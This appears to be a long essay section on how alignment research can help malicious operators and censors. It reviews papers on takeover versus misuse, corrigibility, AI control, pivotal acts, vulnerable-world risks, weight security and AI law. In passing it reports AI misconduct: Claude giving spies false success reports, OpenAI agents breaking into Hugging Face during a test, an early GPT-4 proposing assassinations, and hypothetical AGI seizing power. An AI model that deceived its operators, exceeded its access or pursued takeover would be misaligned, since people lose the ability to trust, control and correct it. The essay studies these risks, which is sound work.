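*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced one of the best-known alignment methods, acknowledges that each step from prompting to human feedback to constitutional methods has made it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, and so also easier to train "pernicious systems". The constitutional method needs much less human feedback. The developer writes a list of principles, and the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them, then learns from the rewritten versions. A model then judges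 which of two answers fits the principles better, and its judgements replace the contractors' rankings in reinforcement learning. The rewriting stage may be especially accessible because it doesn't require an efficient set-up for reinforcement learning on large models. Anthropic repeats the warning in its summary of the method, alongside benefits such as lower cost.

Bai and colleagues also worry that with less human feedback, developers may deploy models that nobody has thoroughly tested or observed. They have in mind developers who miss a fault, but needing less human feedback could also help criminals. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT. If a criminal ring hired that many people to rank phishing messages, any of them could go to the police. Using a list of principles instead of those workers would avoid that risk.

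### What a malicious operator has to keep

Developers often say they want a chat model to be helpful, honest and harmless. A fraud ring doesn't need its model to be harmless to other people, but it does need the model to be helpful to the ring and honest with it. The model has to lie to a bank's customers and then tell the ring truthfully how many passwords it has collected. Research that made models more honest with their users would have helped the spies who misused Claude in 2025, because they had to check its reports of success, some of which were false.

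A malicious operator can leave out refusals but still needs alignment to make the model follow instructions. How much the research helps depends on who the operator is. A government that trains its own model can use the published methods directly. Most criminals never read the papers, because an open-weight chat model already follows instructions when they download it. A new alignment method helps them only once a developer has used it in a model they can get.

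### Takeover or misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine the objection most carefully, in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work and pursues goals that it or its makers chose. Their conclusions about catastrophe therefore don't apply directly to current chatbots, although they think the same tradeoff might exist there in a milder form.

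They start with a dilemma, a starker version of the 2022 essay's case against controllable AI. If an AGI's goals differ from what its designers intended, it has a reason to take control from people, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. A system that far surpasses people could probably do it. If the AGI is aligned, whoever it serves could use it to dominate everybody else, and could carry out a long plan because the AGI does what it is told.

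Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the first half credible but not proven. One objection is that moderate power serves most goals about as well as extreme power. They reply that this is less true of open-ended goals. An agent that wants to have fun tonight can use only a limited amount of power, while an agent that wants to maximise pleasure can always use more.

The second half draws on the philosopher Simon Friederich. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023), he argues that an AGI that always tries to do what its operators want would give them enormous power, and that somebody would almost certainly exploit that power catastrophically in time. He suggests that liberal democracies, if they allow AGI at all, should develop it as a social project over generations, so that it lives in "symbiosis" with people rather than simply carrying out its operators' wishes.

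On this view, the danger follows from the definition of alignment. If a fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want, it will do terrible things whenever they want it to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the definition doesn't specify whom the AGI is aligned with (the alignment target). The people at risk are those outside the target, whose interests the AGI disregards. But if the target includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is excluded, and the argument from the definition fails.

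The reply is logically sound but offers little practical reassurance. The members of such a large group want incompatible things, so somebody still has to decide how to weigh their wishes. A training method also works just as well with a narrow target as with a broad one. A fraud ring can define A as its five members, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that people can often retrain a system that started with a broad target. The reply shows that a system can be aligned without being open to misuse, but not how often this happens.

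Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its target's present goals and keeps them even if the target's goals change. A dynamically aligned system changes its goals along with the target. Suppose a fraud ring builds a model to impersonate one bank, and the bank then tightens its checks. A statically aligned model might keep attempting the old scam, whereas a dynamically aligned one would move on to another bank when the ring does. Dynamic alignment is more useful for any scheme that has to adapt. Static alignment carries more of the takeover risk, because the system's goals can diverge from those of the people it serves.

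Current chat models seem to have both dynamic and static parts. Instruction training makes a model follow whatever request comes next, which looks dynamic, while its refusals reflect a fixed set of preferences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which tendency is stronger. If this description is right, a helpful-only model is roughly a chat model without most of the static part.

### Which techniques add control

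The definition doesn't settle the question, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine who could misuse each of the main techniques and what access that would require.

Representation engineering, like persona vectors, changes a model's internal state, so it can make a model either more or less honest. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so anyone can use it on an open-weight model, but only the developer or someone who has stolen the weights can use it on a hosted one.

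Training on feedback, from people or from another model, requires at least the ability to fine-tune. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that such training increases the risk of misuse by making models more helpful and honest. Training for harmlessness reduces that risk, but they think a model never trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous to begin with, even without harmlessness training. Base models are weak agents, which supports this view.

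They say that a technique which fails to prevent misuse doesn't necessarily cause it. But their verdict on feedback covers two different uses. Developers can use feedback to teach a model to finish tasks or to decline them, and only the first makes the model more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

Corrigibility helps protect against AI takeover but can make misuse easier. A corrigible system lets people correct it, including by changing its goals. Safety researchers want this because the developer may discover a mistake after training. A thief, a new owner or a government that coerces the company's staff could use the same controls to give the system new goals. An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might refuse them, but that firmness would also make it hard to correct if its developers had chosen its goals badly.

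Robustness means behaving reliably when inputs are unusual or hostile. Research on it tries to make a model's behaviour more stable without changing what the model aims at, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no comparably direct path from it to catastrophic misuse. They also think well of AI control, which limits the damage an AI system can do even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. They propose a "worst-case AI safety" programme, which would look for ways to prevent takeover that don't give anybody fine-grained control over a system's behaviour. It's not obvious how much such a programme could achieve, because few people want to buy a product that nobody can control precisely.

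Overall, they conclude that some influential techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, to the extent that those techniques work. They call the matter speculative and note that they looked at only a few techniques in a fast-changing field. They also say that a technique that increases that risk may still be worth using if it reduces the danger of takeover by more.

### When the refusals are the problem

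Research on refusals, classifiers and resistance to jailbreaks can help a government that wants to control what its citizens read, since that government has a great deal of use for a model that refuses to answer their questions. This research looks safe because a fraud ring has no use for a model that refuses to help with fraud.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. Because people disagree about where free speech ends, Ball and Hackemann set a demanding standard for misuse. An application counts as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

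Most of their documented cases come from China, where rules introduced in August 2023 require AI-generated content to agree with "socialist core values". Companies reportedly have to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The procedure is the same as in ordinary refusal training, but the list of forbidden subjects is different.

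Chinese companies also filter the training text with lists of problematic keywords, much as O'Brien and colleagues used a list of terms to remove text about dangerous biology. Other controls act while the model is in use. *Financial Times* journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann presume that a keyword filter or a classifier caught the answer.

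DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, though Nielsen cited the company as having few or no safeguards against biological misuse. DeepSeek evidently knew how to train refusals and did so for the subjects that mattered to it or to its government.

Companies can do this without a government. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers from xAI's Grok that he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon shifted. According to Ball and Hackemann, the changes apparently came from Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer places before every conversation. After one update added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler. A system prompt is quick and easy to change, but it works only because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions. The episode also suggests that xAI's control was crude. Better alignment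 methods would presumably have given the company something closer to the model it wanted, whether that model was benign or harmful.

Alignment research probably does make censorship worse, though Ball and Hackemann don't measure by how much. Governments censored the internet with keyword lists long before chatbots, but those lists work badly against a model that can express the same idea in many ways. Ball and Hackemann discuss the objection that a state can simply ban foreign models, as China has done. A ban doesn't give the state its own chatbot that keeps to the official line, though. Some censorship comes from the training data and needs no alignment method. Western models also censor themselves when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because censors have already filtered the text available for training in that language.

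Resistance to jailbreaks also has a drawback here. Someone in Beijing who wants to read about 1989 could use a jailbreak to get round a model's censorship, just as they could use a virtual private network to get round blocks on websites. Ball and Hackemann report this as an argument that opponents of alignment could make, but they don't accept its conclusion. They want alignment research to continue because people have already reportedly been driven to suicide where a chatbot's alignment was missing or faulty, and because criminals and terrorists could use models without safeguards much more easily. Mistakes will also matter more as models act with less supervision. They ask for better tests for suppressed information that don't depend on a company's cooperation, and enough competing models that users can go elsewhere.

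How useful each method is to a malicious operator therefore depends on whether he wants the model's help or wants to limit what it tells other people.

| Method | Value to a fraud ring | Value to a censor |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | High, because the model is hardly usable without it | High, because system prompts depend on it |
| Feedback from people or written principles | High, because it fits the model to the ring's purposes | High, because it teaches the official line |
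| Corrigibility | Moderate, because a thief could redirect a stolen model | High, because the official line changes |
| Refusals and classifiers | Low | High |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Low, unless victims can question the model | High, because it closes the way round the refusals |
| Filtering the training text | None if it removes knowledge the ring needs | High, because it can remove history |

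The reply that refusals and robustness have no obvious malicious use therefore applies to the fraud ring but not to the censor. The distinction between control and resistance holds fairly well for the evil models that most people worry about, which help with weapons or break-ins. For example, a better classifier for questions about chemical weapons doesn't help anyone make those weapons. The ring's fake bank help page is a small exception, because a chatbot that resists jailbreaks is less likely to reveal the scam.

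### Is easier alignment worse overall?

Some philosophers suggest that alignment work may do more harm than good. The argument began with a proposal by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. A language agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences that people can read. This design might avoid some familiar training failures. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce, and it kept hoarding keys when they were plentiful. A language agent told that keys are for opening chests should collect only as many as it needs.

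Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents would make it easier to align AI with people's intentions, but objects that this includes harmful intentions. He argues that armies, criminals and terrorists have strong incentives to take advantage, so more harmful systems will appear. He adds that being able to read an agent's plans might reassure a group that would otherwise hesitate to use AI to work on a biological weapon for fear of an accident.

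Yum argues that the harm probably outweighs the benefit, using a table of possible outcomes. It lists benefits such as better cancer detection and productivity tools, and harms such as new bioweapons, mass surveillance and scams. He thinks the harms are more likely to be irreversible. He also thinks they spread faster, because criminals don't wait for regulators, and that causing harm is generally easier than sustaining a benefit.

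In his reply, Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, objects that most entries in the table don't depend on alignment. Surveillance and cancer detection both rely on computer vision and on base language models, which will improve whether or not anybody solves the alignment problem. What matters is the difference that an alignment method makes to each outcome:

change in expected harm = Σ (p with the method − p without it) × h

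Here p is the probability of an outcome, h is how bad it is, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mass surveillance has a 40% chance with or without easier alignment, so it adds nothing to the total, however bad it is. Easier alignment raises the chance of a catastrophic biological attack from 1% to 1.5% and lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 3% to 2%, and each would do 100 units of harm. The higher chance of an attack adds 0.5 units of expected harm and the lower chance of a takeover removes 1, so the method reduces expected harm by 0.5 units. If the chance of a takeover had fallen only to 2.8%, the method would have increased expected harm by 0.3 units.

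The answer therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows, but Kirk-Giannini points out that Yum's table omits one of them. The table includes bioweapons but not a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which is what the language agent proposal was meant to prevent. The omission also undermines Yum's point about irreversible harm, because an AI takeover would be at least as hard to reverse as anything on his list.

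Yum discusses misalignment elsewhere and says its results are often harmless. His examples include a virtual assistant that gave unhelpful answers about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini answers that the worry is about advanced systems that are competent at something nobody intended. OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in 2026 while working on a test, are much closer to that worry than to Yum's virtual assistant. Yum's conclusion is milder than his argument. He says avoiding language agents altogether would be too rash, and asks for separate measures against malicious people and misbehaving machines.

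### Would companies have made obedient models anyway?

Besides arguing that alignment is unstable, Nielsen objects that alignment research makes AI acceptable to customers and governments and so speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities. His main example is human feedback training, which Paul Christiano and others developed from the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped set off a race between companies with enormous sums to spend. Faster progress also means that militaries and criminals get variants of the same models sooner.

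Nielsen compares alignment to the arm strength of a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. She probably needs stronger arms, but if she trains nothing else she will eventually swim worse. He doesn't conclude that developers should leave their models unaligned, but he would prefer more of the effort to go into institutions and defences outside the AI companies. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made a disaster more likely.

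One reply is that commercial demand would have produced obedient models anyway, because customers pay for a model that does what they ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that companies have an incentive to align models with their users even where this weakens measures against misuse. Nielsen himself describes alignment research as largely "market-supplied safety". If he is right, a researcher who resigns from such work will usually be replaced within weeks, and the AI race will hardly slow down.

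His claim is stronger about the past. In the mid-2010s there was no market for chatbots like ChatGPT, and people concerned about safety did much of the early work on human feedback. Others would probably have found something similar once language models were good enough to sell, since ranking answers is not an obscure idea and the training took little computing power. But even a year or two's delay would have given everyone else more time to prepare. Nobody can know how long the delay would have been.

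Companies have more commercial reason to fund some kinds of alignment work than others, which matters to researchers choosing what to work on now. Customers pay for models that follow instructions and work reliably on long tasks, and a malicious operator needs these same abilities most. Companies gain much less from safeguards against rare catastrophic requests, because ordinary customers notice those safeguards mainly as false alarms, although the fear of scandals, lawsuits and strict regulation gives companies some reason to pay for them. If everyone who worries about misuse stopped doing alignment research, companies would probably keep making their models more obedient and put less work into the safeguards.

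## Can aligned models and public rules hold back unaligned ones?

Training a model to refuse requests has no effect on a model that somebody else runs. But a software company can use a well-behaved model to repair the security holes that a fraud ring's model would exploit, and some writers think a much more powerful well-behaved model could stop the ring from getting a model at all. Governments can also limit who gets the chips and model weights.

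### Using one aligned AI to stop the others

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for outright prevention in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He assumes that dangerous AI will spread once somebody can build it, because the graphics processors that train and run AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects that two years after the leading developer can build a system able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker groups. He argues that an agreement by all the big developers to hold back would only delay the problem, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide.

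An aligned AI doesn't stop others from building an unaligned one just by being harmless. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is harmless too, but building one won't prevent a careless company from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first careful developer has to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single very large task that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs. He says he doesn't advocate this and means it only as a mild overestimate of the power such a task would take.

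He also thinks no easier version exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop rival developers who don't want to be stopped. The careful developer would therefore need an AI that could kill everybody but doesn't, and would have to align it correctly on the first serious attempt, which is much harder than making a chatbot polite.

The argument depends heavily on how destructive the AI is. A model that writes phishing messages wouldn't justify destroying the world's chips, however many fraud rings get one. The argument's point about timing applies better to today's models. Open-weight models have been following the leading ones within months, so a company trying to use its lead to stop everyone else might have even less time than Yudkowsky allowed.

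### When everyone's AI obeys

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), alignment researcher Seth Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their operators' instructions rather than pursue the good of humanity as a whole. He reasons that the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values, and that obedience is probably easier to train.

Herd doubts that anybody will then carry out a pivotal act. If AI improves gradually, an early AGI won't be able to make tiny robots that melt chips. It would have to hack into rival projects and watch the world for new ones, and this could fail or escalate to nuclear war. The people in charge might also lack the nerve to try. So AGIs that can improve themselves would spread to more and more owners, until one owner told an AGI to hide, build its own factories and take over.

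Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. His version has many players and only one round, because whoever attacks first probably wins.

The number of players matters a great deal. Suppose that each owner has a chance h of attacking in any given year, and that they decide independently. The chance that n owners get through T years without an attack is

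(1 − h)^(nT)

If h is one in a thousand, nine owners have about a 64% chance of lasting 50 years, while a hundred have less than a 1% chance. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Herd offers their long standoff as a somewhat hopeful comparison. A reader replied that more nuclear powers could mean more deterrence, because an aggressor has to reckon with all the others. If so, h would fall as n rises. But deterrence requires that victims can still strike back, and Herd assumes that the first attack is usually decisive.

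Another reader rejected that assumption, saying that most fields don't favour the attacker so strongly and that biotechnology comes closest. A third noticed that Herd's argument requires attacks to be both easy and hard. If the first attack wins permanently, it is itself a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be as difficult as he claims. The reply was that an act can succeed and still be bloody, so decent people might keep putting it off while the worst person with an AGI might not. This preserves much of Herd's worry, but it makes the outcome depend more on who owns the AGIs than on how many there are.

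After the discussion, Herd wrote that none of the suggestions seemed workable. He hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AI to enforce it, and share the benefits so that other governments agree. No advance in alignment would guarantee that this happens.

### Who gets to stop everybody else?

In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to AI companies planning a pivotal act. He agrees that one safe AGI won't help if somebody else later builds an unsafe one, but he disagrees that the first company therefore has to shut the others down by force. He thinks the company will probably develop abilities on the way to AGI that influential outsiders had thought impossible. It can demonstrate these to them, and they can then help bring in regulation. Critch would like humanity to have some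 way of destroying the chips that a runaway AI uses, but he doesn't want AI companies to build it.

He also argues that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. If a company intends to sabotage its rivals, the rivals will probably hear about it from former employees, which gives them reason to hurry and to fear for their own safety. Other institutions won't want to work with the company, and its staff will feel pressure to act rashly before a competitor can stop them.

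Critch's alternative partly exists. Government institutes in Britain and the United States now test leading models, including Chinese ones, and publish what they find. Acting on the results is harder. For example, people could still download Kimi K3 after the two institutes assessed it.

A reader of *Pivotal Act Intentions* suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. Somebody with an overwhelmingly powerful AI would need no allies, and a government that everyone obeyed would hardly need AI. Yudkowsky's claim that a weak AI can't help overlooks this. It may be true for a company with no legal powers, but a government that can already inspect data centres needs much less from its AI.

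Even a successful pivotal act would leave somebody with the power to stop everyone else from building AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) that a future controlled by AI or a few unelected people would not be good, even if everyone were well off. He also doesn't trust a model's good character to prevent abuses of power, because a model in a classified facility may have no idea what its work is for, while a human official can go home, talk to the neighbours and read the news. He expects significant pressure to use models with fewer refusals in such facilities. If he is right, some of the people who want unaligned models will be officials of elected governments.

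### Repairing what unaligned models would attack

Unaligned models would matter less if attacks made with them usually failed. Barak thinks this will probably happen with software. Companies now earn more from new features than from fixing faults, and other people often bear the cost of a break-in. He contrasts this with TeX, a typesetting program. Donald Knuth stopped adding features to it in 1990 and has only fixed faults since, so it is now nearly free of them. If AI makes programming very cheap, companies will no longer have to choose between features and repairs. Eventually they might be able to prove mathematically that an important program does what it should.

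Repairs also have an advantage over attacks. Once somebody fixes a flaw in a browser, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the fix.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is an attempt to give defenders a head start, as is OpenAI's decision to reserve GPT-5.6's most sensitive abilities for people it trusts. AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in computer security gives a rough idea of how long such a head start lasts. If an organisation repairs a fraction r of its remaining flaws each month, the share still open after m months is

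(1 − r)^m

| Repairs each month (invented rates) | Flaws open after four months | Flaws open after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of those remaining | 24% | 8% |
| 5% of those remaining | 81% | 70% |

A head start helps organisations a lot if they can install updates and watch their networks around the clock, but it does little for those that can't. Many hospitals and city halls probably lack the money for staff to do this. Barak expects AI agents to do the work for them, but giving the best models only to a few vetted security companies won't by itself get those agents to the hospitals. He therefore thinks that in computer security, helping defenders deserves at least as much attention as blocking attackers.

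This forecast comes from an employee of a company that sells such models, and he admits that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders do. Hidden instructions can also manipulate the agents that protect a hospital. And some fraud works by deceiving people, which a software update can't prevent, though a bank can warn its customers about fake messages or delay suspicious payments.

Barak is less sure about biological weapons. Attackers need materials and equipment as well as information, which helps explain why such attacks are rare while computer break-ins are common. But he thinks many people could get the materials and equipment, so a lack of information may be the main thing holding them back. He wants governments to detect new viruses early, develop vaccines quickly, stock better protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Since open-weight models keep improving, he regards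 models' refusals to answer questions on these subjects as a way to "buy time" for this work.

More generally, he argues that if more computing power makes an AI more intelligent, and well-meaning people have much more of it than attackers, then they should win most contests by anticipating what attackers will do. That is plausible when the contest is mostly thinking, as when both sides search a program for flaws, but less so when defenders have to manufacture a vaccine and get it to billions of people while the virus is spreading.

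The two cases also differ in how many failures people can tolerate. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts and defences stop each one with 99% probability. On average, one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are break-ins at separate companies, one company has to recover from a breach. If each is an attempt to release a highly contagious virus, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and one release may be enough to cause a pandemic.

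### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but can't put them back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck.

Bostrom's thought experiment concerns the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have begged his colleagues not to publish, but explaining why would have spread the secret. A government could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass.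 Sooner or later, though, people would have worked out the method and used it.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that the world's economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from secretly breaking the law, countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

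If the hypothesis is true, a good defence against most attacks won't be enough. A capable unaligned model could help somebody find or use the one technology that nobody can defend against.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. Nielsen's candidates for a black ball include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Some scientists think ordinary immune systems wouldn't recognise them. Several researchers who were working towards such organisms have publicly given up the work and explained the danger. This is a rare example of people abandoning a possible black ball, and it probably helped that few others had the skills to continue. A capable model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests could give those skills to more people.

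There is better evidence that a few people want catastrophe. Nielsen describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted, and attacked people with sarin gas and other chemical and biological weapons. Dozens of people died. The cult had money and motive, and the main thing it lacked was competence, which a helpful AI could supply.

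Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will cope, for instance by screening orders for viral sequences, involving the police and using AI to help. He accepts that fixing problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions and should keep working in the short term, but he doubts whether institutions can keep up when technology jumps. Shortly before the first atomic bomb exploded, Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that it would never go off.

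Bostrom thinks general protection against black balls would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. Aligned models could make this less intrusive. Barak suggests that AI monitors could check how people use powerful models, with strict limits on what they report and no access for human staff. But whoever sets those limits can change them, and a dictator would have many uses for such a system. An unproven hypothesis is a weak reason to build one, though a much better reason to take cheap, narrow precautions. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that their customers don't need their own machines. Barak is more optimistic than Bostrom but wants much the same precautions for DNA.

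### Keeping models from bad principals

A fraud ring's well-trained model is an example of what *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls the bad principal problem. The principal is whoever the model is aligned to. Better alignment makes ChatGPT more likely to refuse a criminal, because its principal is OpenAI, but it makes harm easier when the criminal is the principal. Alignment can't solve this problem, so somebody has to keep capable models away from bad principals or make misuse fail.

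Governments could license the development of powerful AI, refuse licences to people who are likely to misuse it, and control access to very large clusters of chips. Guest and colleagues think it matters more to prevent people from getting the weights of models that others have built, because removing a finished model's safety features is far cheaper than building a model. They want developers to protect their weights better and governments to consider limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models, which the public could still use as hosted models.

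A company's most dangerous weights may be ones it never meant to release. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that was trained only to be helpful. When an outside tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leading people in the field and named them. Someone who stole that version wouldn't have had to remove any safety training to get such answers.

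Keeping weights secure helps only while the developer is ahead, because criminals have no reason to steal a model once someone publishes an equally capable one. Limits on computing power also weaken with time. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two thirds each year, and a rule covers models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A model that takes 5 × 10^25 calculations today falls under the rule, but two years later someone could match that model with about 5.6 × 10^24 and avoid it. Regulators can lower the limit, but then it covers many more ordinary companies.

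Licensing has another justification, which Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model earns its developer 10 units and benefits society by 50 in total. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose 100 units and society would lose 10,000. The developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 0.5%. If alignment work cuts the chance from 20% to 5%, the developer will want to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, and society will be worse off. A regulator could block the release until the risk fell further.

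A licence can't restrain the government that issues it, though. Guest and colleagues' examples of bad principals include totalitarian governments that use AI for mass surveillance. Only other countries could hold such governments back, for example by restricting chip exports.

An international limit would also be hard to check. Barak warns that a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model, and that very intrusive inspections could concentrate power. A pause could protect the companies already ahead, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that had tested bombs before it. He still thinks governments should research ways to verify a pause and keep it as an option.

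### What the law requires

Existing laws are much milder than a licensing system. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against hostile users, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It doesn't specifically require developers to train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a developer who skipped safety training would have to reduce the risks in some other way, which is difficult after publishing the weights. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but these safety duties still apply to them if their models are among the most capable.

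The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most capable group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. By Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5 falls below that line, although the European Commission can also add models for other reasons. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Stripping the refusals from a published model with a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning uses far less than that.

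California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The largest developers of these models must publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks, follow those plans and report serious incidents to the state. The law largely lets developers choose their own safeguards.

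China's 2023 rules control what chatbots may say in much more detail, but they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company's chatbot therefore has to comply, but someone abroad can download the company's weights and run them without such controls.

Public rules matter because they affect the companies whose models a fraud ring might use. They won't deter the ring itself, which is already breaking the law.

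### The case for publishing weights

Limits on open weights would also affect many people who mean no harm. Researchers learned much of what they know about removing safeguards, and about how bad behaviour spreads through a model, by experimenting on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Anyone who keeps a copy is safe from the kind of change Elon Musk made to Grok, because the developer can't alter a model on somebody else's computer. And if a few companies controlled all the capable models, they could decide which topics everyone else could discuss with AI.

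Some of the usual arguments for openness call only for wide access, which a developer can provide through a hosted service without publishing the weights. Barak is glad that nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, and fears a world in which only governments and AI companies have the best models. Journalists, courts and legislators need strong AI to keep watch on a government that uses it. He adds that faults are more likely to go unnoticed in a model that only a few insiders can use.

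A model hosted by a company can also deter people in a way that an open-weight model can't. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model for something illegal. He may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but he has much more to lose if the company might detect him and expose the whole plan. He faces neither risk with a downloaded model.

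So the case for publishing weights is mainly that it makes users independent of the developer, who in turn can no longer monitor use or recall the model if releasing it was a mistake. Whether the benefit outweighs the risks depends on what the model can do. Barak wants restrictions "narrowly tailored" to specific risks that people can measure. That standard would let a developer publish the weights of a model that writes good phishing messages, since criminals already have several such models. It would not allow publishing a model that gave novices much more help with a dangerous virus than anything they could already download.
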